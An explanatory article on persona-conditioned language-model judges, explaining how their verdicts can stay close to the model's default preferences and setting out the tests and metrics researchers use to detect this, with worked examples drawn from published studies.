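# Regression toward the model's default preferences in persona-conditioned judging

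## What is a persona-conditioned judge, and what does it mean for one to fall back on its default?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades or compares pieces of text, usually other models' answers, in place of a human rater. A persona-conditioned judge first reads a description of a particular person, then predicts which answer that person would prefer. Sometimes the judge falls back on its default, meaning that it gives roughly the verdict it would have given without the description. It then misrepresents the preferences of people with uncommon tastes or opinions.

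### Judges in place of human raters

The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's pairwise format, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it. Pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they tend to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) still lists these two formats as the common ones.

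An ordinary judge prompt doesn't specify a particular reader. Zheng and colleagues, for example, instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. They don't specify how much detail is good, or for whom. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a letter indicating the winner or a tie.

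Developers use such judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook since updated, puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of a model's label at less than one cent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers. Each comparison took them 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model. Developers use judges' verdicts to fill in leaderboards, but also as rewards when they train new models and to pick the best of several candidate answers to show a user, so a judge's leanings can end up in the products.

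Most judges are instruct models, which developers make by taking a base model, trained only to predict text, and training it further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Lambert illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush and then drifts into the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stops.

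A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train or select other models' outputs. It usually learns from pairs in which a person preferred one answer, *y*₁, to another, *y*₂. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) )

Here *x* is the question, *r* is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The formula has terms for the question and the answers but none for the rater. If 70 of 100 raters prefer *y*₁, the best fit puts its score about 0.85 above that of *y*₂, since σ(0.85) is roughly 0.7. The higher score applies to everyone, including the 30 who preferred *y*₂.

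### Adding a persona

This pooling is the main reason for adding a persona. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) object in *PERSONAJUDGE* that a judge built to match pooled preferences simulates the consensus of a crowd, which may not match any individual's preferences.

There are also practical reasons to use persona-conditioned judges. Personalization is now a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users, as *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, yet researchers often test it on simulated users because real ones are hard to recruit. A persona-conditioned judge can play the simulated user or produce training data. *LLMRouter* (2026), software for sending each query to whichever of several models suits it best, used a judge with short personas, such as a 71-year-old retired nurse from Italy who volunteers in hospice care. The judge compared two answers in that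 role, and its choice became the label used to train the router. The models that wrote the answers never saw the persona, so whatever the router learned about the nurse's preferences came from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) studies judges that estimate how groups such as women or Black annotators would rate the offensiveness of a comment.

A persona prompt is text placed before the task that describes the person. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the persona (the person's attributes) from the persona cue (how those attributes reach the model). A cue can be a name, an explicit statement of age or gender, or an earlier conversation from which a model might infer these attributes. An explicit statement can be worded in several ways. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*,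 Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used three to steer a model toward the views of Democrats. They gave the party affiliation as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of free-text biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat.

The amount of information varies just as much. Some personas give only age, gender and employment, which fit a very large number of people. Others add a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings. He and colleagues replace the description with up to eight of the person's earlier judgments, in some conditions adding a transcript of the person explaining them aloud. Prompts also differ in the role they assign. The *LLMRouter* judge acts as the nurse, whereas the judge in *EpiPersona* (2026), a method for modeling individual preferences, reads a user's preference profile and predicts which response that user would choose.

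### One judgment, step by step

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) sets out the procedure that most later work follows.

Suppose a persona prompt describes Ines, a 68-year-old retired bookkeeper in Portugal who likes direct answers and dislikes caveats. The model acting as judge also receives a question about whether a ten-year-old washing machine is worth repairing, along with two responses. Response A weighs the cost of a repair against the price of a new machine, adds five caveats and recommends asking a technician. Response B advises against the repair if it would cost more than half the price of a new machine, and adds nothing else. The judge predicts which response Ines would prefer; Dong and colleagues also had it state its certainty on a scale from 1 to 100. The researcher then compares the prediction with Ines's own choice. Repeating this over many people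 and questions gives a rate of agreement, which is often low; random guessing would reach 50%.

To find out what the persona contributed, the researcher runs the same question and responses again without it. The model is now an unconditioned judge, and its verdict is the default preference. He et al. call their version of this the "Base Judge", a name that does not refer to base models. The default still reflects a point of view. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) treats a chatbot without a persona prompt as still playing a character, the helpful assistant that its later training made standard. On that account, a persona prompt has to replace one character with another.

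### Four verdicts that can come apart

Suppose that Ines chooses B, that most people choose A, and that the unconditioned judge also chooses A. If the persona-conditioned judge answers A, it has got Ines wrong, but nobody can tell whether it matched the public or its own default. A choice between two responses has room for only two different verdicts (three with a tie). A rating scale has room for more. Let everyone rate the cautious response A from 1 to 100, with these invented results:

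| Whose verdict | Rating of response A |
|---|---|
| Ines, the described person | 20 |
| Portuguese pensioners, the person's group (typical rating) | 45 |
| The population majority (typical rating) | 65 |
| The unconditioned judge, i.e. the default preference | 85 |

A persona-conditioned judge that answers 45 has matched Portuguese pensioners as a group but not Ines. One that answers 65 has matched the general public. An answer of 85, the model's default, suggests that the persona had no effect. Whether the default matches the majority view has to be checked for each question, because the two can differ even in a model trained on human preferences.

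The members of a group also disagree with one another, so the group's verdict is less simple than it looks in the table. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Both sexes gave the same average rating, a little below the middle. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest, so a judge that returned the women's average would have given a rating that none of them chose. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compare a judge with the whole distribution of a group's ratings.

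### Staying put and overshooting

A persona-conditioned judge regresses to its default when its verdict stays closer to the default preference than the described person's real verdict warrants. Ines's real rating is 65 points below the judge's default of 85. If the judge reads that she dislikes caveats and lowers its rating to 78, it has moved only 7 of those 65 points. Staying at the default is not always an error. If Ines had rated the response 85, a judge that stayed at 85 would have been right.

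In a stereotype shift, the verdict moves toward what the model associates with a group, but it moves further than the group really differs or in the wrong direction. Suppose the persona prompt gives only age, country and former occupation. If the model associates old age with a wish for caution, it may raise the rating from 85 to 95, although Portuguese pensioners typically give 45. If it associates old age with impatience, it may lower the rating to 10. That is close to Ines's 20, but only by coincidence, because the model would also give 10 for a neighbor of the same age and occupation who rated the response 60.

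Another difficulty is that the shorter prompt omits the one fact that matters. Dong and colleagues call this persona sparsity, and give the example that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about their favorite drinks. Neither a person nor a model could work out Ines's 20 from age, country and occupation alone. A wrong verdict is therefore weaker evidence against the judge when the persona is sparse than when the prompt mentions the caveats.

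Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, describe a similar pair of faults in systems that adapt their writing style to a user. A system can score well by producing long, polite, cautious text that a judge likes whoever the user is, or by relying on stereotypes about which styles different kinds of user prefer. Their benchmark is designed so that neither strategy helps. Each simulated user has a trait, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden random table links the trait to a liking or a dislike for some quality in responses, such as persuasiveness. Each link is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the researchers redraw the table for each run. A response that ignores the user therefore scores zero on average, however much the judge favors it, and so does one based on a stereotype. To do better, a system has to learn from the evidence about users. Because real tastes are not random,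 a good score on *APM* shows that a system can learn preferences, but not that it knows those of any actual population.

### Real verdicts, unusual opinions and missing groups

Evidence about actual people has to be collected from them, and two datasets supply much of it. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Each rating is linked to a profile of the participant's demographics, values and wishes for AI behavior.

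Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers and demographics of US respondents. From these they computed the distribution of answers to each question for the US public as a whole and for each of 60 demographic groups.

Such data let researchers distinguish minority opinions from underrepresented groups. A minority opinion is a view that fewer than half of the relevant people hold, whatever group its holder belongs to. An underrepresented group is a demographic group whose judgments are scarce in the data or poorly matched by the model. For example, a White American graduate with an unpopular view on gun laws has a minority opinion but belongs to a group with plenty of data, while a member of a group with hardly any data may agree with the majority on nearly everything.

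Underrepresented groups can be large. The PRISM sample skews White, Western and educated and includes only English speakers, while most of the world's people live outside the West. Occhipinti and colleagues use "minority groups" to mean groups that known biases of language models put at a disadvantage.

Opinions also vary from question to question, so it helps to count individual items. A deviation item is one on which a person's label differs from the majority label. Someone who agrees with the majority on 90 of 100 questions has ten deviation items. A judge that always gave the majority's answer would be right about this person 90% of the time but wrong on all ten deviation items.

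## How can one tell that a judge has fallen back on its default?

Accuracy alone cannot show that a judge has fallen back on its default, because a judge that ignores the persona can still predict most of a person's verdicts by giving the majority's answer.

He and colleagues show that a predictor can often match individual annotators without using anything that distinguishes one from another. Their 32 annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could prefer either answer or neither, with three annotators on each item. A predictor that always gave the item's majority label matched individual annotators 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness. The persona-conditioned judge, which was given up to eight of the annotator's past judgments, averaged 49% and 53% on the same items. The comparison is unfair to the judge because the majority label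 draws on human verdicts that no judge is given, including the annotator's own verdict on that item.

### Running the judge with and without the persona

The most direct check is to compare the conditioned judge with the unconditioned one. In He and colleagues' experiment, adding personal examples raised average accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

Researchers can also count how many verdicts change when they alter the persona, but a model may answer even the same prompt differently. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated survey respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. About 29.5% of GPT-5-mini's answers differed when they sent it identical prompts twice, and 52.9% changed when they deleted the persona's three most influential attributes, so only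 the excess over 29.5% is evidence that those attributes mattered.

Extra text can also move a verdict regardless of its content. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, controlled for this with a placebo. They gave GPT-4o and Claude either a real annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education, or irrelevant details such as height, zodiac sign and house number, then asked the models to rate how offensive or polite a text was. If a house number moves the rating as much as an age does, the judge is reacting to the presence of a profile rather than its content.

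Unchanged verdicts are just as ambiguous. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests whether a description of someone's attitude to risk affects unrelated choices, such as the color of a phone case. A model that ignored the description would pass, so the experiment also includes a choice between sales regions, where the attitude to risk should matter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, had the model first estimate how a broad population would rate a post, then state whether the described annotator would rate it higher, lower or the same. This shows, for each item, whether the model reports any shift from its starting point. However, the reported shift may not determine the final verdict, since the model's own shifts did not consistently produce better predictions than shifts taken from a randomly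 chosen item.

### Items on which the person disagrees with the majority

Deviation items are judgments on which an annotator departed from the majority, so a judge gets no credit on them for predicting the majority label. He et al. defined the majority as the label chosen by at least two of the three annotators and dropped items on which all three differed. Annotators departed from the majority on 20.2% of the harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of the helpfulness judgments. A judge that always chose the majority label would score zero on these, whereas the persona-conditioned judge got 36.7% and 36.0% of them right, respectively.

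That is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing among three labels would score 33%. A judge that contradicted the majority every time would do better still, at the cost of getting every other item wrong. He and colleagues therefore also calculated what they call alignment lift:

lift = P(judge departs from majority | person departs) − P(judge departs from majority | person agrees)

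A judge that departs from the majority at random has a lift of zero. The paper's judge had a lift of 0.117 on harmlessness. Together with the paper's other figures, this implies that it departed from the majority on about 59% of deviation items and 48% of the rest. When it departed on a deviation item, it chose the annotator's actual label 62% of the time, against 50% by chance, so it had learned something about individuals, but not much.

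Deviation items are also weak evidence because they record departures from the population majority, which may not be the model's default. On harmlessness, the human annotators chose the neutral option 43.9% of the time, while the four unconditioned judges chose it in 0.9% to 2.3% of cases. Suppose two annotators are neutral and the third prefers answer A. An unconditioned judge that almost never answers "neutral" has a good chance of matching the third annotator without any information about that person. A fair test has to compare the persona-conditioned judge with the unconditioned one on the same deviation items.

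Some disagreements with the majority may also come from slips or passing moods. He and colleagues did not have annotators judge the same items again later, so it isn't clear how many of these disagreements would recur.

### Substituting another person's data

A judge that improves after reading eight of Ines's past judgments may have learned about Ines, but it may also have learned how people in general use the rating options, which it could have learned from anyone's judgments. To separate the two, He and colleagues put one annotator's examples in the prompt and scored the judge's predictions against a different annotator's verdicts, keeping the model, format and number of examples the same.

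The judge's accuracy on harmlessness was 47.7% with the right person's examples and 45.0% with someone else's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% and 47.1%. The harmlessness advantage was absent with one example (44.3% against 44.5%) and reached about four points with eight (50.1% against 46.0%). One would expect this pattern if the judge were gradually learning about a particular person.

The judge may still have learned something simple, such as how often a person chooses "neutral". Some annotators choose it far more often than others, and a few examples can reveal that habit. He and colleagues compared the judge with a rule that always predicts the individual's most frequent label. The rule scored 50.2% on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness, and the judge was not significantly better on either task. The swap therefore shows that the judge used personal information, but not that it learned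 why the person preferred one answer to another.

Researchers can make the same kind of swap with a written persona. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gives some personas the opposite party label and keeps their twelve other demographic attributes the same, so any consistent change in the answers must come from that label.

### Comparing whole distributions

To compare a judge with a group's whole distribution of ratings, Occhipinti and colleagues read the probabilities it assigns to the five answer options and rescale them to add up to 1. They then measure the distance between the two distributions with the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which treats probability as a pile of earth and calculates how much of it has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other:

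EMD(*p*, *q*) = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, summed over *k* = 1, …, *K* − 1

Here *p* is the judge's distribution, *q* is the group's, and *K* is the number of scale points. *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are cumulative: each is the total probability of a rating of *k* or lower. (At the last point both equal 1, so it adds nothing.) Predicting 2 when everyone chose 1 gives an EMD of 1, and predicting 5 gives 4. A similarity score and a measure of the persona's effect follow:

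*s* = 1 − EMD/(*K* − 1)

Δ*s* = *s*(with persona) − *s*(without persona)

The score *s* runs from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match. Both terms of Δ*s* use the same group's ratings as the target, so a positive value means the persona brought the judge closer to that group's ratings.

The Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness shows how one can tell that a judge has fallen back on its default. The judge was Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

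| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Judge, no persona | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Judge, man persona | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Judge, woman persona | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

Adding up from the left gives the cumulative values. For the unconditioned judge they are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and for the men 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The four comparisons are:

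| Comparison | Sum of differences | EMD | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no persona | 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Men, man persona | 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Women, no persona | 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Women, woman persona | 0.34 + 0.47 + 0.24 + 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

The man persona raises *s* by about 0.15, and the woman persona by only about 0.04. Yet with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the judge's average fell from 0.62 without a persona to 0.05 with the woman persona, overshooting the women's real average of 0.375. A small Δ*s* can therefore mean either that the judge's ratings barely changed or that they changed too much.

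Each group has only four raters, so one person can reverse the result. If one of the two women who chose 1 had chosen 2, *s* would be 0.70 without the persona and 0.61 with it, and Δ*s* would fall from +0.04 to −0.09. One comment is not enough to measure how well a judge represents women, so Occhipinti and colleagues average over thousands of texts.

Researchers can also measure movement without using real people's ratings at all. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, give a model statements typical of a trait, such as agreeableness, and ask whether it would make other statements of the same kind. Their index for steering toward the trait is:

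γ⁺ = [*W*(*p*, *p*⁺) − *W*(*p*′, *p*⁺)] / *W*(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, also called EMD. *p* is the model's normal behavior, *p*′ is its behavior after the prompt, and *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the two extremes. A model that is already very agreeable can't become much more agreeable, so a low index in that direction doesn't prove that it resists the prompt. A high index doesn't prove accuracy either, since the target is an extreme and not the view of any real group.

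### The slope test

To distinguish staying put from overshooting, researchers can compare the size of the judge's movement with the size of the real difference. For several groups, they plot how far each group's average rating lies from the average of all raters (horizontal axis) against how far the persona moves the judge from its default (vertical axis), and fit a line:

judge's shift = *a* + *b* × group's real difference

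The slope *b* shows how strongly the judge reproduces differences between groups. A slope of 1 is faithful. Between 0 and 1 the judge regresses to its default, above 1 it exaggerates, and below 0 it gets the direction wrong. The constant *a* is a push that every persona produces, whichever group it names. Suppose that three groups really differ from the overall average by −10, 0 and +10 points on a 100-point scale:

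| Judge | Shift for the −10 group | Shift for the 0 group | Shift for the +10 group | Slope *b* | Push *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −10 | 0 | +10 | 1 | 0 |
| Regressing | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Exaggerating | −18 | 0 | +18 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Faithful, with a push | −4 | +6 | +16 | 1 | +6 |
| Regressing, with a push | +3 | +6 | +9 | 0.3 | +6 |

In the last row, the judge raises its rating for a group that rates lower than average. Anyone who looked only at that group might conclude that the judge had the group's views backward. The other two groups show that the judge puts the groups in the right order but understates the differences between them, and that it raises its rating for everyone. This push is a separate error, although it can accidentally make the ratings more accurate. If the default is six points too low for everyone, a push of +6 corrects it.

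Suchecki and Florès apply a version of this test to survey answers. For each simulated respondent, they estimate the average answer of real people with the same 31 attributes, then measure how steeply the model's answers rise with that estimate. Real respondents' answers have an average slope of 0.94, so that is a more realistic benchmark than 1. To remove the constant error, they subtract the difference between the model's average and the human average on each question from the model's answers. This left the slopes unchanged, but GPT-5-mini's mean squared distance from the expected answers fell from 0.773 to 0.434 times the variance of human answers. Much of the model's error was therefore a shift that was the same for all respondents.

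An average slope can hide opposite errors on different questions. For example, GPT-5-mini's slopes ranged from 0.21 to 1.28. The test also concerns the typical person with a given profile, so a judge with a slope of 1 may still be wrong about an individual such as Ines.

### Sharp predictions, small groups and wording

Instruct models tend to put most of their probability on one or two answers, whereas base models spread it out. On a scale from 0 (complete concentration) to 1 (an even spread), the instruct models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study averaged 0.27 and the base models 0.92. A judge can score well on EMD just by spreading its probability. If it assigned 0.2 to every rating, whatever the text, it would score 0.85 against the four women above, more than the 0.67 that Llama 70B achieved with the woman persona.

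Mode accuracy can check this. It counts a prediction as correct only when the judge's most probable answer is also the group's most common one, so spreading probability over the other answers does not raise the score. The base models' benefit from personas grew under this measure, so their flatter predictions cannot explain it. But mode accuracy is crude. In the example, it gives the woman persona full credit because 1 was the women's most common rating, and it does not detect the overshoot. It is best used alongside *s*.

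Small groups create a different problem, because a group with one rater per text has all its probability on a single point, while a group with five usually has a broader distribution that is easier to approximate. Occhipinti and colleagues check for this with density matching, in which they keep one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, recalculate the scores, and average over 20 such draws. Most of the differences between groups in base models shrank considerably, so the number of raters accounted for much of them. They also resample the annotators to see how much the remaining results depend on who happened to take part.

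Random noise in the groups' measured differences, which are plotted on the horizontal axis, also flattens the slope test's fitted line and makes a faithful judge appear to regress toward its default. Averaging over more raters and texts reduces this error.

Averaging can also reveal an effect that individual scores hide. Wang and colleagues divide a person's judgment into a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the person's demographics, and an individual remainder that demographics cannot predict. If the remainders are independent and have variance σ², then for *n* annotators:

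expected squared error = error in predicting the systematic part + σ²/*n*

One annotator's ratings vary for reasons that demographics do not capture, and this variation can hide an improvement in how well the judge predicts the average rating. In one study's three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Adding demographics to the prompt barely changed balanced accuracy on individual labels (from 0.587 to 0.589), but it reduced the squared error for each text's average rating from 0.191 to 0.132. Unchanged accuracy on individual labels is therefore not enough to show that a judge ignored the persona.

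Finally, results depend on how the prompt expresses the persona. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues on writing and advice tasks. Responses under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but the cues led to different conclusions about whether the model treated groups differently. Differences between personas were significant in 1 of 24 comparisons when a name appeared in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), and in 20 of 24 when the user stated the attribute outright.

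No persona wording has proved best everywhere. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested nine ways of presenting a persona to five open models. Presenting the attributes as an interview, or implying them through a name, brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups and reduced stereotyping. Occhipinti and colleagues tried an interview format on their judges, and for instruct models it made the effect of the persona worse, lowering Δ*s* by 0.020 on average. The tasks differ, so a format that works for surveys may not suit a judge. The test should therefore be repeated with several wordings, each time giving the unconditioned judge the same wording with only the personal details removed.

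## Does the persona change the verdict, or does general quality decide it?

A judge that ignores the persona can still agree with Ines when one response is accurate and clear and the other is muddled, because nearly everyone then chooses the same one. To separate the influence of the persona from that of general quality, one can write the judge's preference for response A over response B as a sum:

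margin = (quality of A − quality of B) + (fit of A to the person − fit of B to the person)

"Quality" here means whatever appeals to readers in general, and the judge chooses A if the margin is positive. Suppose that A leads by 30 points on quality but suits Ines 20 points less well than B. The margin is 30 − 20 = +10, so a judge that accounts perfectly for Ines's preferences chooses A, and so does a judge that ignores them. The persona changes the verdict only if it favors the weaker response by more than the quality gap. A dataset full of pairs with large quality gaps will therefore produce high agreement whether or not the judge uses the persona.

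### The first systematic test

Dong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of persona-conditioned judges in June 2024. Their models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Command R+) are now old, so the accuracy figures no longer describe the best available judges. The comparisons between conditions are still useful, and a similar pattern appeared in a 2026 experiment with a newer model.

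They used four datasets, but the judge compared chatbot responses only on PRISM. They started with 1,000 items, kept pairs that the participant had rated more than 10 points apart, shuffled the order, and removed refusals and any response from the judge's own model. On OpinionQA, the judge predicted people's answers to 15 two-option survey questions, with 200 respondents for each.

In the other two tasks, the judge had to pick the text written by the described person. Empathic Conversations contains essays about upsetting news stories. Personal Reddit links posts to their authors' attributes, and the other text in each comparison came from someone with a similar profile.

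| Dataset | What the judge predicts | Accuracy with persona | Accuracy without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Who wrote a text | 94.6% | – |
| PRISM | Which response the person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The person's survey answer | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | Who wrote an essay | 59.1% | 49.8% |

Random guessing would score 50% on each task. The figures with a persona are for GPT-4. GPT-4's high score on Personal Reddit is not good evidence that it can predict tastes, because the texts often reveal the answer. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, when it aired in 1990 and 1991, was probably in their late forties in 2024.

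It is unclear which model produced the figures without a persona. The paper's caption names Command R+ for both columns, but the with-persona figures match GPT-4's main results exactly, so the caption is probably wrong. If GPT-4 produced both columns, the persona added 4.3 points on PRISM, 6.0 on OpinionQA and 9.3 on Empathic Conversations. If Command R+ produced the no-persona figures, they should be compared with its own with-persona results, and the gains shrink to 3.5, 4.1 and 4.3 points.

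On PRISM, the persona accounted for a small part of GPT-4's success as a judge. GPT-4 beat chance by 22.8 points with the persona and by 18.5 without it. On Empathic Conversations, a judge that knows nothing about the author can only guess, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the persona. OpinionQA falls between the two. Neither survey answer is better written than the other, so the judge without a persona probably got its 57.5% by guessing the more common opinion.

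### Removing details from the persona

Dong and colleagues also shortened the persona to see how much the details mattered. The percentages below are calculated from the preprint's counts of correct answers, with its high- and low-certainty items added together. (One cell in its table is a misprint, so the count for Command R+ with the full persona on PRISM comes from the main results.)

| Persona | GPT-4, PRISM | Command R+, PRISM | GPT-4, OpinionQA | Command R+, OpinionQA |
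|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 72.7% | 71.9% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 67.1% | 58.8% | 54.6% |

On PRISM, GPT-4 did as well knowing only a person's religion as it did with the full profile. Dong and colleagues attribute this to one response often being so much better than the other that the choice is obvious whoever the person is. That fits the dataset, whose responses come from 21 models of varying ability, and removing near-ties probably made the differences in quality larger. It also fits the drop on OpinionQA, where the answers don't differ in quality.

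However, a judge can reach different verdicts with the same accuracy. GPT-4 got 720 PRISM items right with the full persona and 723 with religion alone, but the full persona could have corrected 50 verdicts and made about as many others wrong. Dong and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed. Command R+ scored almost five points lower on PRISM when it had only the person's religion, so the other details did affect the accuracy of one of the two judges.

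The version that Dong and colleagues published in November 2024 replaces the religion-only test with separate tests of location, ethnicity and education. Given only one of these attributes, GPT-4 scored between 58.6% and 61.1% on PRISM, and Command R+ scored between 50.5% and 53.1%. A judge that ignored the attribute and chose the better response should have scored about 68.5%, the rate without any persona.

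GPT-4's new runs covered 818 to 860 items instead of 991. If those items came from the same set, the missing ones can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4 should still have scored about 67% or more on the rest even if it had been right about every missing item. The items or prompts may have changed in some other way. Or a nearly irrelevant fact may lead the judge to reject the better response, in which case the persona does change verdicts, but for the worse. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right, so the comparison with and without a persona is better evidence than the one-attribute tests.

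A newer model shows the same small gain on PRISM. *P-GenRM* (2026), which introduces a personalized reward model, reports a preliminary experiment that used OpenAI's o3 as the judge on 15% of the dataset, with results averaged over five runs. Without user information, o3 was right 62.4% of the time. Demographics raised this to 63.3%, and the person's own statement of how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. The best result was 66.2%, when o3 had that statement, the person's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality matter, and a persona it had first inferred itself.

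These levels can't be compared with GPT-4's because the two studies selected their items differently. Within the experiment, though, o3 achieved most of its accuracy above chance without any information about the person, and adding demographics raised accuracy by less than one point.

### What the judge's certainty measures

Dong and colleagues hoped that a judge could at least recognize when a persona was too thin to support a prediction. They counted a verdict as high-certainty if the judge rated its certainty above 80. On PRISM, GPT-4 got 108 of its 120 high-certainty items right (90.0%, although the paper prints 90.8%) and 70.3% of the other 871. On OpinionQA, it got 80.4% of its 480 high-certainty items right and 60.2% of the rest.

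Weaker models' certainty ratings were less useful for identifying reliable verdicts. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it reported high certainty (56.8%) than when it did not (57.8%). Llama 3 70B rated its certainty as high for about three-quarters of its PRISM verdicts, so the rating did little to identify the reliable ones.

Even GPT-4's certainty ratings may have reflected the responses more than the person. The prompt's instructions were to base certainty on evidence in the user profile and to give ratings above 80 only for direct and explicit evidence. A person's religion rarely provides such evidence about which chatbot response they would like. Yet in the preprint, when the profile contained only religion, GPT-4 reported high certainty on 92 PRISM items and got 88% of them right. On OpinionQA, the number of high-certainty items fell from 480 to 10. The most likely reason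 for the difference is that one PRISM response can be obviously better than another, which isn't true of survey answers.

The published version again suggests the opposite, since GPT-4 reported high certainty in none of its verdicts on PRISM when it was given only location, ethnicity or education. If the preprint's result holds, filtering by certainty raises accuracy partly by selecting pairs on which most people agree, and it discards many of the pairs on which a persona could have mattered.

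### People do this badly too

Dong and colleagues tested how hard the judge's task is by having 30 American adults do it on 300 OpinionQA items. Three people read each profile and predicted the answer. Their majority prediction was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, while individual annotators were right 59.6% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other on only about 60% of items, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

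GPT-4 scored 79.2% on high-certainty items and the annotators scored 71.4%, but these were different sets of 48 and 42 items, small enough that the gap could easily be due to chance. The finding that GPT-4 and a small group of people did about equally well overall is more solid. It suggests that part of the judge's error probably comes from what the profiles leave out, and a judge with little information may have good reason to lean toward the common answer. The experiment can't show whether general quality would sway people less than it sways a model, because no response in OpinionQA is better than another.

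### The right ranking of models, the wrong favorite

Kirk and colleagues collected better evidence on that point in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned, and each talked with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which: a standard one, one trained on all participants' preferences, one trained to adapt to the individual, and one with personal information in its prompt. The participants then ranked the four versions. GPT-4o predicted each participant's ranking from the same four conversations and the participant's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI behavior.

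Across 1,855 sets of conversations, GPT-4o's estimates of the models' overall popularity correlated at 0.99 with their popularity among participants, although it swapped the top two models. It identified a participant's favorite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time, which is a rough ceiling for GPT-4o's accuracy.

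Even 25% is too low a baseline, because some models were more popular than others. The study's odds ratios imply that participants ranked the most popular model first about a third of the time, so a rule that always picked that model would have been right about as often. GPT-4o beat that rule by around seven points. Some of that advantage could come from the persona, and some from recognizing which conversation had gone well. Kirk and colleagues do not report a run without the persona, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

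When the results are converted into pairs of models, GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the participant's order, well below GPT-4's 72.8% on the original PRISM. The tasks differ in several ways; for example, Dong and colleagues removed near-ties. But the gap is what one would expect if differences in general quality explained much of GPT-4's accuracy in the earlier test, since four versions of Llama differ less in quality than 21 unrelated models.

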